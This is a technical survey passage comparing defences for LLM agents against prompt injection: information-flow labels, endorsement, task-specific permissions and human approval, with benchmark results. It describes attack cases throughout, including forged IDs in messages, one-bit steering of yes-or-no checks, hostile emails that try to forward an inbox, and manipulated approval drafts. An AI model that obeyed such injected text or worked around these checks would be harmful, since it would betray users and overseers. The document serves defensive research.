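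CaMeL's weak point is the arguments that an agent passes to its tools. In a demonstration in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, a homeowner asks an agent to give his daughter access to the front door and says that her ID is in a recent message. An attacker has added text to the message that substitutes another ID. The agent follows its plan exactly and gives the wrong person access. A policy that rejects IDs from messages would stop the attacker, but it would also stop the agent from giving the daughter access.

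Outside text can also influence an action without supplying any of its values. If the program books an urgent appointment whenever a message mentions chest pain, the appointment details may all come from clinic systems, but the sender still decides whether the booking happens. CaMeL's strict mode therefore treats everything inside that branch as influenced by the message. This mode stopped all of Choi and colleagues' forged records but greatly reduced utility.

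Li and colleagues describe CaMeL as having near-zero attack success and high utility on AgentDojo, but it performed much worse in their own tests on AgentDyn.

### FIDES hides text that would lower the label

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which keeps one label for the conversation and another for each value. Each label records the data's integrity (trusted or untrusted) and who may read it. When two values are combined, the result is trusted only if both values are, and only people who may read both may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one email and Bob, Carla and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

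Small programs around the tools attach the labels, field by field if necessary. For example, an email's sender can be labeled trusted if the mail server has authenticated it, while the body is untrusted. When a field would lower the conversation's label, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a variable name. The model can use that name as an argument, and FIDES fills in the text after the model has finished. The conversation's label stays high unless the model reads the variable's contents.

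For a consequential tool call, the basic rule is

permit = (the choice of tool is trusted) ∧ (every argument is trusted)

When a call sends data out, a second rule requires every recipient to be among the permitted readers. Designers can relax the first rule for particular arguments. For example, a messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with them on. These counts exclude some cases that AgentDojo scored as successes, including three against FIDES with its checks on. The excluded cases were calls that the policy had blocked, actions that it deliberately allowed, and attacks that changed text but not the agent's actions. A company that relies on the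 agent's summaries might want to count the attacks that changed text.

The test also had unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the labels covered every attack. The absence of successful attacks is good evidence that the check works with correct labels, but a company has to label its data before it knows where attacks will come from.

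### How far the labels spread

The main objection to all such systems is that labels spread until the agent can do nothing useful. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls this "label creep" and warns that it can make agents unusable unless there is a safe way to relax the labels. Long tasks are affected most. If each tool result independently has a 10% chance of containing outside text, a session has a 73% chance of encountering none in three results and a 48% chance in seven. Tasks average about 3.5 steps in AgentDojo and 7.1 in AgentDyn.

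Costa and colleagues also tested an ordinary agent with a single label for the whole conversation, so their results show directly how much such a label reduces task completion. These are the shares of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when not under attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | One label per conversation | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
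| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Labelling values separately recovered part of the loss in three settings, but not in travel. The travel policy allowed many tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so a single label caused little loss there, and GPT-4o had trouble with FIDES's variables. With o1 instead of GPT-4o, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, and its average lead over the single label grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variable names.

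Some of the remaining failures were avoidable. In one Slack task, the agent listed all the channels although the user had named the one it needed, and reading the list lowered the label. Other failures were intended, as in several banking tasks that require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks the resulting payment because a stranger may have written the file.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the number, type and arrangement of agents in a simulator. Some designs reduced the loss of utility, but design alone couldn't fully prevent it. The simulator doesn't provide a rate for real deployments, but the cause of the loss is general. If labels can only fall, a system that keeps reading outside text will eventually have the lowest label.

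One possible option is to find which messages influenced the model's answer, regenerate the answer from those alone, and drop the labels of the rest. Costa and colleagues say their framework could accommodate this, but for simplicity they let every answer inherit the labels of everything in the context. The other options are to let a stranger's text through only in a very narrow form, or to have someone with authority raise its label.

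### What a yes-or-no answer lets an attacker decide

FIDES can have a second model, which has no tools, read the hidden text and return an answer of a fixed type. The type may be yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text, and it becomes part of the answer's label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject an untrusted sentence, because an attacker can hardly fit an instruction into a yes or no.

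The attacker can still choose which of the two answers the second model gives, and that one bit is enough to decide a yes-or-no permission. Suppose the second model reads a message to Northside and reports whether the sender is a patient who needs urgent care, and the rule opens the record if the answer is yes. The decision would be deny without the message, but a suitably worded message changes it to permit, so the system lacks decision integrity.

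With k yes-or-no answers, an attacker can select any of 2ᵏ outcomes. Thirteen answers allow 2¹³ = 8,192 outcomes, so if an agent used them to choose among the records of Northside's 6,000 patients, the message's author could pick any patient. A failed reading can serve as a third possible answer, besides yes and no. *PerMIT* (2026) removes this signal by returning the same placeholder whether the reader failed or found nothing useful.

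In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The second model first answers yes or no. If yes, it extracts the details, and the agent passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. Whoever wrote the email therefore decides whether an event is added, as well as its time and participants. That is tolerable for a calendar entry, which the user can delete, but would be dangerous for a payment. The reported results don't test this protection because Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of the system they evaluated, judging them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

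A clinic can safely use typed answers for decisions that a stranger is already allowed to make. For example, an answer could determine whether a message goes to the appointments queue or the general inbox, both of which staff read.

### Raising a label on purpose

Endorsement is a deliberate, controlled step that raises the integrity label of data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes it as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The purpose matters because a phone number may be good enough for returning a call but not for resetting a password.

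*PerMIT* lets a value from an untrusted source reach a sensitive action only after the user confirms that exact value. In the front-door example, the homeowner would see the ID before the agent used it. He presumably doesn't know his daughter's ID by heart, so ordinary code should also look up the name registered to the ID being confirmed and show it to him.

For agent memory, *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires confirmation from at least two independent parties before trust can rise. The parties must use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains, so one attacker can't supply the second confirmation by opening another email account.

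An endorsement should also expire after use. *Agent libOS* (2026) applies this rule to confidential data. Each approval covers one release of exact content to one destination, and any change to the content or its sources requires a new approval. The same design would suit the manager's $40 refund, because her approval would not extend to a request for $400.

Outside text must not be able to trigger the endorsement. Suppose the clinic's program endorses a patient number whenever a typed answer is "yes". Even if the endorsing code is sound, the stranger who types the answer decides when it runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for agent programs, combines the endorsed value's label with the label of the condition that led to the endorsement, so the value remains untrusted if the condition was untrusted.

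Automatic endorsement would spare people from repeated confirmations, which they tire of. Costa and colleagues mention raising a document's label after a prompt-injection classifier has passed it, but warn that this could weaken the guarantees. The warning is justified, since Prompt Guard flagged none of Choi and colleagues' forged records and would have let all of them become trusted. *Causality Laundering* (2026) argues that whatever raises trust must be outside the language model and resistant to manipulation. Code can meet that standard for narrow facts, such as whether a phone number matches the staff directory, but a person should judge whether a letter gives good medical advice.

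### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDyn shows how much worse defences perform when a task depends on what the agent finds. Li and colleagues tested ten defences, including CaMeL but not SEAGENT or FIDES. Some of their results with GPT-4o are below.

| Defence | What it does | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.33% | 55.52% | 37.80% |
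| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as outside text | 55.00% | 52.24% | 27.61% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Discards tool results that seem to contain injections | 60.00% | 20.80% | 27.15% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that the task seems not to need | 8.33% | 4.91% | 4.22% |
| Progent | Applies and updates rules for tool calls | 6.67% | 5.83% | 1.69% |
| DRIFT | Checks departures from an initial plan | 30.00% | 27.09% | 0.83% |
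| CaMeL | Runs a fixed program and tracks values | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL scored zero on all three measures with all 12 models, and Ma and colleagues also found that it completed no AgentDyn tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the zeros to CaMeL's fixed program. In one of their scenarios, a bank responds to a large payment by emailing a one-time password, and a program written before the payment has no step for fetching it. If they are right, the zeros are weak evidence about labels on values. CaMeL may also have failed because it needs policies specific to each setting, a requirement that kept it out of *AutoDojo*'s tests.

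FIDES might do better because it doesn't commit to a program in advance. It could extract the one-time password into a variable and pass it to the bank's tool without showing it to the planning model. It would have more trouble when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's email, because the action then depends on the email's text. A typed answer would work only if the designer had listed the possible actions beforehand.

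AgentDyn can't measure how much endorsement would recover. Agents kept stopping to ask for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. The automated test required this, but it left no one whose approval could raise a label.

Recent models make the trade harder to justify on test scores alone. With no defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.67% of AgentDyn's tasks when not under attack, and attacks that Li and colleagues adapted to the scenarios succeeded in 3.0% of cases. A company whose agent books meeting rooms might accept that risk, but a clinic probably shouldn't, because a sender who finds wording that works can reuse it to target other patients' records.

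### Wrong labels

All these guarantees depend on the labels, and labeling untrusted text as trusted is much worse than the reverse. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that works from a screen and masks text that outsiders may have written. If it masks a button by mistake, the agent can't read the button, but if it misses a hostile comment, the attacker's text reaches the planning model and the guarantee fails. It is therefore sensible to treat unknown sources as untrusted by default, but the untrusted label then spreads faster, which creates constant pressure to relax the default.

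On API-Bank, SEAGENT wrongly blocked two tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or registering an appointment. The SEAGENT paper suggests that a real deployment could label the Wikipedia tool as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, and the paper's labelling instructions class everything published through public channels as unfiltered. Relabelling the tool would prevent both false alarms, but it would also give anyone who edits Wikipedia a way to influence the agent's use of sensitive tools.

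For their tests, the designers had o1 propose labels and people check them. To see how well this works, they had the model and human annotators label 80 InjecAgent tools independently. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

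| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | 1.0000 |
| Integrity of its output | 0.9217 |
| What it does | 0.8884 |
| Privacy of its output | 0.8723 |
| Sensitivity | 0.7670 |
| Overall | 0.9456 |

The overall figure overstates agreement. It is higher than the average of the five, 0.89, probably because pooling labels from different sets makes chance agreement look less likely. Agreement is weakest on sensitivity, which all four of SEAGENT's tested rules use. In one disagreement, the model rated a tool that opens web pages as low in sensitivity, while the annotators rated it moderate because it could lead users to phishing sites. With the model's label, none of the rules against untrusted sources would match, and SEAGENT would permit the call by default.

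Human review caught that error, and the designers conclude that most of the model's labels need only minor corrections. But kappa measures agreement, so it can't reveal mistakes the model and the annotators share. Reviewers who see the model's answer first may also be slower to question it than annotators who work independently.

Even a correct label may be too coarse. SEAGENT gives a mail tool one integrity label that can't change while the agent runs, so a message from the ward manager gets the same label as one from a stranger. Labels on separate fields are more precise, but only if someone sets them individually. As *Causality Laundering* points out, fields that all inherit their parent's label provide no more information than one label for the whole item. Even a correctly labelled message body can contain a forged sender that a model mistakes for the real one.

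A label may also correctly show who recorded a value but not who chose it. In one of Costa and colleagues' tasks, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was untrusted, so FIDES hid it. The amount was trusted, and the agent changed the password because the amount was large. The labels were all correct, and the policy allowed the change. But a bank records whatever amount a sender transfers, so in a real account a stranger could trigger the same change by making a large payment.

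## Rules and approvals fixed before outside content arrives

An integrity label protects the clinic by removing permissions once the agent has read a stranger's email, so Reyes may lose access to the record she asked for. The clinic could instead decide what the agent may do before the agent opens any messages. Only trusted input would then set the agent's permissions for the task, and anything the agent read later could narrow them but not widen them.

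Suppose Reyes selects patient 311 on a screen that the agent can't operate and presses a button to start a task. Ordinary code adds a condition to the clinic's rule for that task:

(tool = open record) ∧ (patient = 311) ∧ (time < 2:00 p.m.)

With this permission in place, the clinic could drop the condition on outside messages for this tool. The agent reads the inbox, including a supplier's email, and opens record 311 as planned. If a stranger's message leads it to request record 512 instead, the decision point denies the request. The appointment check cut the number of records a stranger could get the agent to open from 6,000 to 40, and this permission cuts it to one.

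Let A₀ be the set of tool calls that the trusted input permits, and Aᵢ the set that remains after the agent's i-th reading. The principle is

Aₙ ⊆ … ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

Every call that the system permits after n readings was already in A₀, so the system has decision integrity. It also limits confused deputy attacks, which decision integrity alone doesn't do, because someone who steers the agent can choose only among the calls in A₀. A smaller A₀ gives more protection. If the agent may also email anyone, a message could still cause it to send record 311 to a stranger.

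### Permissions that people write

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a framework in which users can grant each permission by hand. A permission pairs a resource with an action, such as

Year(2026)::Month(June), read

which lets the agent see the user's calendar for June 2026. Each application supplies a function that works out which permissions a tool call needs. The framework subtracts the ones the user has granted and lets the call through only if nothing remains.

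In a demonstration with GPT-5.4-mini, an agent with the June permission could check availability in June. The framework stopped it from reading July, and from adding an event on 29 June because that requires "create" rather than "read" permission. The agent then needed one new permission to book flight DL 1847 and another to read the user's credit card. The same permissions apply in a web browser, where the framework covers the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees them.

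Users grant the permissions, but a programmer writes the function that interprets them. Sharma and Grossman's example for a calendar looks for six words in a tool's name, such as "add" or "edit", and treats a tool as read-only if its name contains none of them. A tool called "delete_event" would therefore need only permission to read. This is sample code, and the paper says the conservative choice is to require broad permissions for unmapped tools. Still, the mistake is easy to make, and a user who has granted only "read" has no reason to suspect it.

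*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the clinic's attribute-based rule. Its policies can refer to the agent's identity, the tool and its arguments, the addresses it contacts and the session history. Each policy allows a call, denies it or sends it to a person for review. Developers add about ten lines of code to the agent so a central server can check every tool call. The agent's side also supplies the agent's identity, role and trust level, so a clinic would have to make sure these values come from a credential, not the model.

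An administrator writes standing rules like these before anyone knows whom Reyes will treat, so the rules can't name patient 311. AC4A allows permissions for a specific patient, but somebody has to grant one for every task.

### Rules for requests that someone predicted

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, a system meant to avoid both problems by predicting what users will want. During development, a language model reads an application's documentation or code, lists the reasons a user might use each function, and drafts separate rules for each reason. Developers can review these rules. For deleting a file, they might look like this:

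| Predicted intent | Conditions for deleting the file |
|---|---|
| Clean up temporary files | It is in a temporary folder and old enough |
| Remove a specific file | The user named it, and it isn't critical to the system |
| Tidy up duplicates | It is a verified duplicate or out of date, and a recent backup exists |

When a request arrives, another model matches it to one of the predicted intents, and ordinary code applies the rules for that intent. The model that drafts the rules is never given text from outsiders, but the matching model reads the user's request and some environment data, such as configuration files. An outsider who can write to those files may influence which rules apply.

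Gong and colleagues argue that writing rules once is also more consistent. When they had a model generate policies for the same AgentDojo functions several times, the policies scored only about 0.76 for similarity, even with the model's randomness set to zero. In CSAgent, a developer's correction to a rule applies to everyone.

Loosening a rule also affects every user. If a user overrides a denial, CSAgent logs the event as a possible flaw in the policy and may suggest a change. This is useful if the rule was wrong. But if the user approved a stranger's request without reading it, the change could allow such requests for every user unless a developer notices.

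### Rules that a model writes for one task

If a user wants something nobody predicted, CSAgent asks the user what to do or has the agent try another approach. Conseca, which Lillian Tsai and Eugene Bagdasarian presented in 2025, has a model write the rules when the request arrives. As Sharma and Grossman describe it, the model receives only trusted context, such as the user's intent and the system's state, and ordinary code enforces the resulting policy for that one request. A designer has to be strict about what counts as the system's state, because a list of files or calendar events may include names that strangers chose.

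IPIGuard, also from 2025, fixes the order of the work as well. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model draws a graph of the tool calls the task will need and their dependencies. The agent may then follow only the paths in that graph. A forged value can still pass along an approved path, as it can with CaMeL's advance planning.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) starts in much the same way, by having a model write an initial policy from the user's request and the list of available tools. The design assumes that the request is harmless, an assumption that fails if Reyes pastes a stranger's email into it. The model also reads the tools' descriptions, so a hostile description could influence the policy before the task begins. Unlike the other two, Progent then lets a model revise the policy as the agent learns more.

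### A Progent policy from start to finish

A Progent rule has four parts. It allows or forbids, names a tool, sets conditions on the tool's arguments, and specifies what to do about a blocked call, for example:

allow send_slack_msg when {to = "alice"}, fallback: return an explanation

For each tool call, ordinary code tests the forbidding rules first and then the allowing ones. It blocks any call that matches no rule.

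In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, which is also called "alice". One of those emails is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox.

| Policy | What the agent has just read | What the policy allows | Type of change |
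|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ | The user's request | Search for Alice's email | Initial policy |
| P₂ | Alice's email | Also read recent emails, look up Slack details and post to any Slack account | Expansion, which needs approval |
| P₃ | The user's Slack name | The same, but post only to "alice" | Narrowing, which is automatic |
| P₄ | Recent emails, including the attacker's | The same as P₃ | None |

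After each tool call, a model first judges whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the result of the call. If so, a model drafts a new policy with the result in view. Progent then passes the old policy P and the new policy P′ to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. With A(P) as the set of calls that P allows, the update is a narrowing if

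A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. For P₃, the solver looks for a message that may go to "alice" under the new policy but that P₂ would have blocked. P₂ allows messages to anyone, so there is no such message, and Progent applies the update. If the attacker's email persuades the model to add email sending, the solver finds a call that P₃ didn't allow. The update is then an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. An update that removes nine permissions and adds one is also an expansion.

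*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hostile tool results may cause Progent's policy updates to relax restrictions. This criticism seems to describe an earlier version. In the current version, a model can still draft a looser policy, but the policy takes effect only after approval.

The solver checks only whether a change narrows or widens permissions, though, and a narrowing can also be harmful. Suppose the user approves P₂, and hostile text then leads the model to restrict Slack messages to "eve" instead of "alice". P₂ already allowed messages to Eve, so the solver accepts the update as a narrowing, and the summary can now go only to her. The mistake was to approve a permission to post to anyone. It would be safer to have ordinary code look up the user's Slack name first and put that name in the request for approval.

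### What the low attack rates measure

The six systems differ in what the rule writer has seen and in how much evidence supports them. The figures for Conseca and IPIGuard are the ones Ma and colleagues cite.

| System | Who writes the rules | What the writer has seen | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC4A (March 2026) | The user, usually | The task | Case studies only |
| AgentGuard (May 2026) | An administrator | Neither the task nor outside text | None measured |
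| CSAgent (September 2025) | A model, with developers | The application's documentation or code | Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 47.18% to 1.97% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Conseca (2025) | A model | The request and trusted context | 60% utility on 20 Linux tasks |
| Progent (April 2025, since revised) | A model | At first the request, later also tool results | Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o |
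| IPIGuard (August 2025) | A model | The request, before any outside text | 67% utility, attack success under 1% |

CSAgent reports blocking more than 99.36% of attacks, based on the geometric mean of its attack success rates on three test sets (1.97%, 0.11% and 1.21%). The ordinary average is 1.10%, so the difference is small here, but a geometric mean is a poor choice because it would be zero if one test set had no successful attacks, however badly the system did on the other two. Only AgentDojo's cases were prompt injections. The other two test sets paired a user's request with an action that didn't fit it.

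CSAgent also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed during attacks on AgentDojo, from 53.75% to 35.48% overall and from 64.76% to 18.10% on the Slack tasks. Gong and colleagues explain that many tasks depend on email or web pages, which they classed as untrusted. Their test also ended a task as soon as CSAgent blocked a call, whereas a real user could have stepped in.

For Progent's main results, Shi and colleagues configured it to approve every expansion automatically, as a careless user might. That is a fair worst case, but it disabled Progent's central guarantee. The 1.0% and the fall from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another set of injection tests, therefore measure how well the August 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote and revised policies while attackers tried to mislead the agent. Three further attacks, some aimed directly at the updates, raised the success rate only slightly. These results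 are encouraging about the model but provide little evidence about the solver.

With the initial policy frozen, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, but this is expected because the reviewer was assumed never to let the agent send money to unrestricted recipients and to reject any malicious address.

They also left out two AgentDojo attacks that try to make the agent recommend a different hotel. Progent can't prevent them because recommending a hotel is part of the agent's job. The clinic's permission for record 311 has the same limit. A stranger's message can't make the agent open another record, but it may still influence what the agent writes about record 311.

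### When the email contains the task

The main objection to fixing permissions in advance is that many tasks have requirements that become clear only once the agent starts reading. Alice's email is an example, since the user's request didn't mention Slack.

AgentDojo hardly tests this, but AgentDyn does, and the results there are much worse. Progent and IPIGuard each completed fewer than a tenth of its tasks, while undefended agents completed about half. With completion rates this low, most users would switch the protection off.

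The right response probably depends on what the request leaves open, which in *AutoDojo*'s classification may be nothing, a parameter or the action itself.

For a fully specified task, the system can refuse anything outside the initial permission. Progent's setting that denies every expansion gave the lowest attack success of the fully automatic settings. Some of these tasks will still fail because they need a step that nobody mentioned, such as logging in to a shop. A designer can add routine steps like that to the initial permission.

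For an open parameter, the permission can cover a range of values instead of one. If Reyes asks the agent to answer whichever of today's patients has written in, the clinic could let the agent open the record of any patient who has an appointment with her that day. A stranger's message may then influence which of those records the agent opens. This is acceptable only if the clinic would tolerate any choice within the range, so allowing any of her patients that day may be reasonable, but allowing any bank account isn't.

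An open action is harder, because no sensible range covers "do what this email asks". The agent can read the email, report what it found and stop. Reyes then decides what she wants and starts a new task with its own permission. Her second instruction counts as trusted input even though the email prompted it, just as a manager's refund decision does after she reads the customer's complaint. This takes Reyes some time, and when the stakes are high it works only if she checks the email itself, since the agent's report may repeat false claims from it.

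Progent's approvals are quicker because a model drafts the wider permission and Reyes only has to accept or reject it. But the draft may contain something she would never have asked for, and she has to notice it. People find that harder than stating what they want, particularly when the draft is mostly right.

### What an approval has to specify

To a decision point, an approval is another attribute, and "approved = yes" is far too vague a value. The rule needs to establish that the right person approved this particular call and that the approval is still good:

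valid = (approver has authority) ∧ (tool = approved tool) ∧ (arguments = approved arguments) ∧ (now < expiry) ∧ (not yet used)

AC4A shows what happens without the last two conditions, because its permissions stay in force until somebody removes them. In Sharma and Grossman's example, a user lets the agent write to a certain date to change one event, and nothing would then stop the agent from deleting the user's other appointments that day. They suggest single-use permissions, but leave open who should decide when a permission expires. AC4A also can't yet express a purchase limit such as $200 directly, so a developer would have to define "checkout under $200" as a separate resource.

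Fisher points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that replaces broad, static scopes with more detailed permissions. A clinic could use it to get approval for one payment of a stated amount to a stated supplier, and the payment service could check the payment request against those details.

Some arguments don't exist yet when the user gives approval. If Reyes approves an email to Dr Osei before the agent has written it, the approval can fix the recipient but not the text. That is probably enough for a routine appointment reminder, but if the message contains test results, the system should show Reyes the finished text and send exactly that, with any later edit requiring a new approval.

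The description an approver reads also matters, since an agent's own explanation of why it needs access can mislead even a careful approver. AC4A and CSAgent use better sources. When AC4A blocks a call, its dashboard shows the missing permission, which ordinary code calculates. CSAgent's rules come with a short explanation that their author wrote during development, so a stranger's email can't supply the wording.

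In one AC4A mode, a model drafts the missing permission and the user confirms it. This is convenient, but Sharma and Grossman warn that prompt injection could manipulate the model. If the agent needs to read the calendar for June, the draft might cover the whole year, and a busy user could easily accept it. The framework can calculate the exact permission the call needs, so it could show that permission next to the draft. Another mode, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO, grants whatever the model drafts without asking the user. They say it provides no security beyond a log.

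A request for approval can be an attack. Fisher warns that an agent requesting additional input may ask for passwords or other sensitive information, which would let the agent impersonate the user. An approval screen should therefore accept only a decision, never a credential typed into the conversation.

### How often people say yes

Even a well-described request may get little attention. Fisher compares the problem to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker who has someone's password sends login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. Agents that constantly ask for permission train their users to click "allow" so that work can continue. The log then records that a person approved the action, although nobody really considered it.

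Few studies have measured approval rates. The paid testers in Anthropic's study caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, though nurses might be more careful with their own patients' records. If people caught dangerous expansions in Progent at a similar rate, manual approval would be much closer to Progent's automatic approval than to the perfect reviewer in its tests.

Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. This figure measures how often users would have to decide, not how often they would approve. At that rate, an agent that made 200 updates a day would need approval 12 times. If one request in a thousand were hostile, its user would see a hostile one about every 83 working days, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones. The share of updates needing approval would probably be higher in tasks like AgentDyn's,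 where the agent regularly discovers new steps as it reads.

An agent can ask for approval less often if the user approves a whole plan at once. Fisher mentions that AI companies are working on approved "flight plans" for agents' actions, which could reduce consent fatigue and keep sensitive information out of prompts. At the start of her shift, Reyes could approve a plan that lets the agent open the records of the 12 patients she will see and draft a note for each, but not send anything. She would decide once, at a quiet moment, and ordinary code would enforce the plan for the rest of the day.

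The agent must draft the plan before it reads the inbox. Otherwise, a stranger may have contributed one of the steps, and a single click would approve that step along with the rest. The plan should also list specific records or a narrow range, because "handle today's patients" would let the agent decide its own permissions.

The agent would still make some requests outside the plan, but they should be rare enough for Reyes to read them properly. If she refuses to let it open record 512, ordinary code should block further requests for that record until she starts a new task, however the agent words them. Otherwise, an agent controlled by an outside message could keep asking until she gives in.
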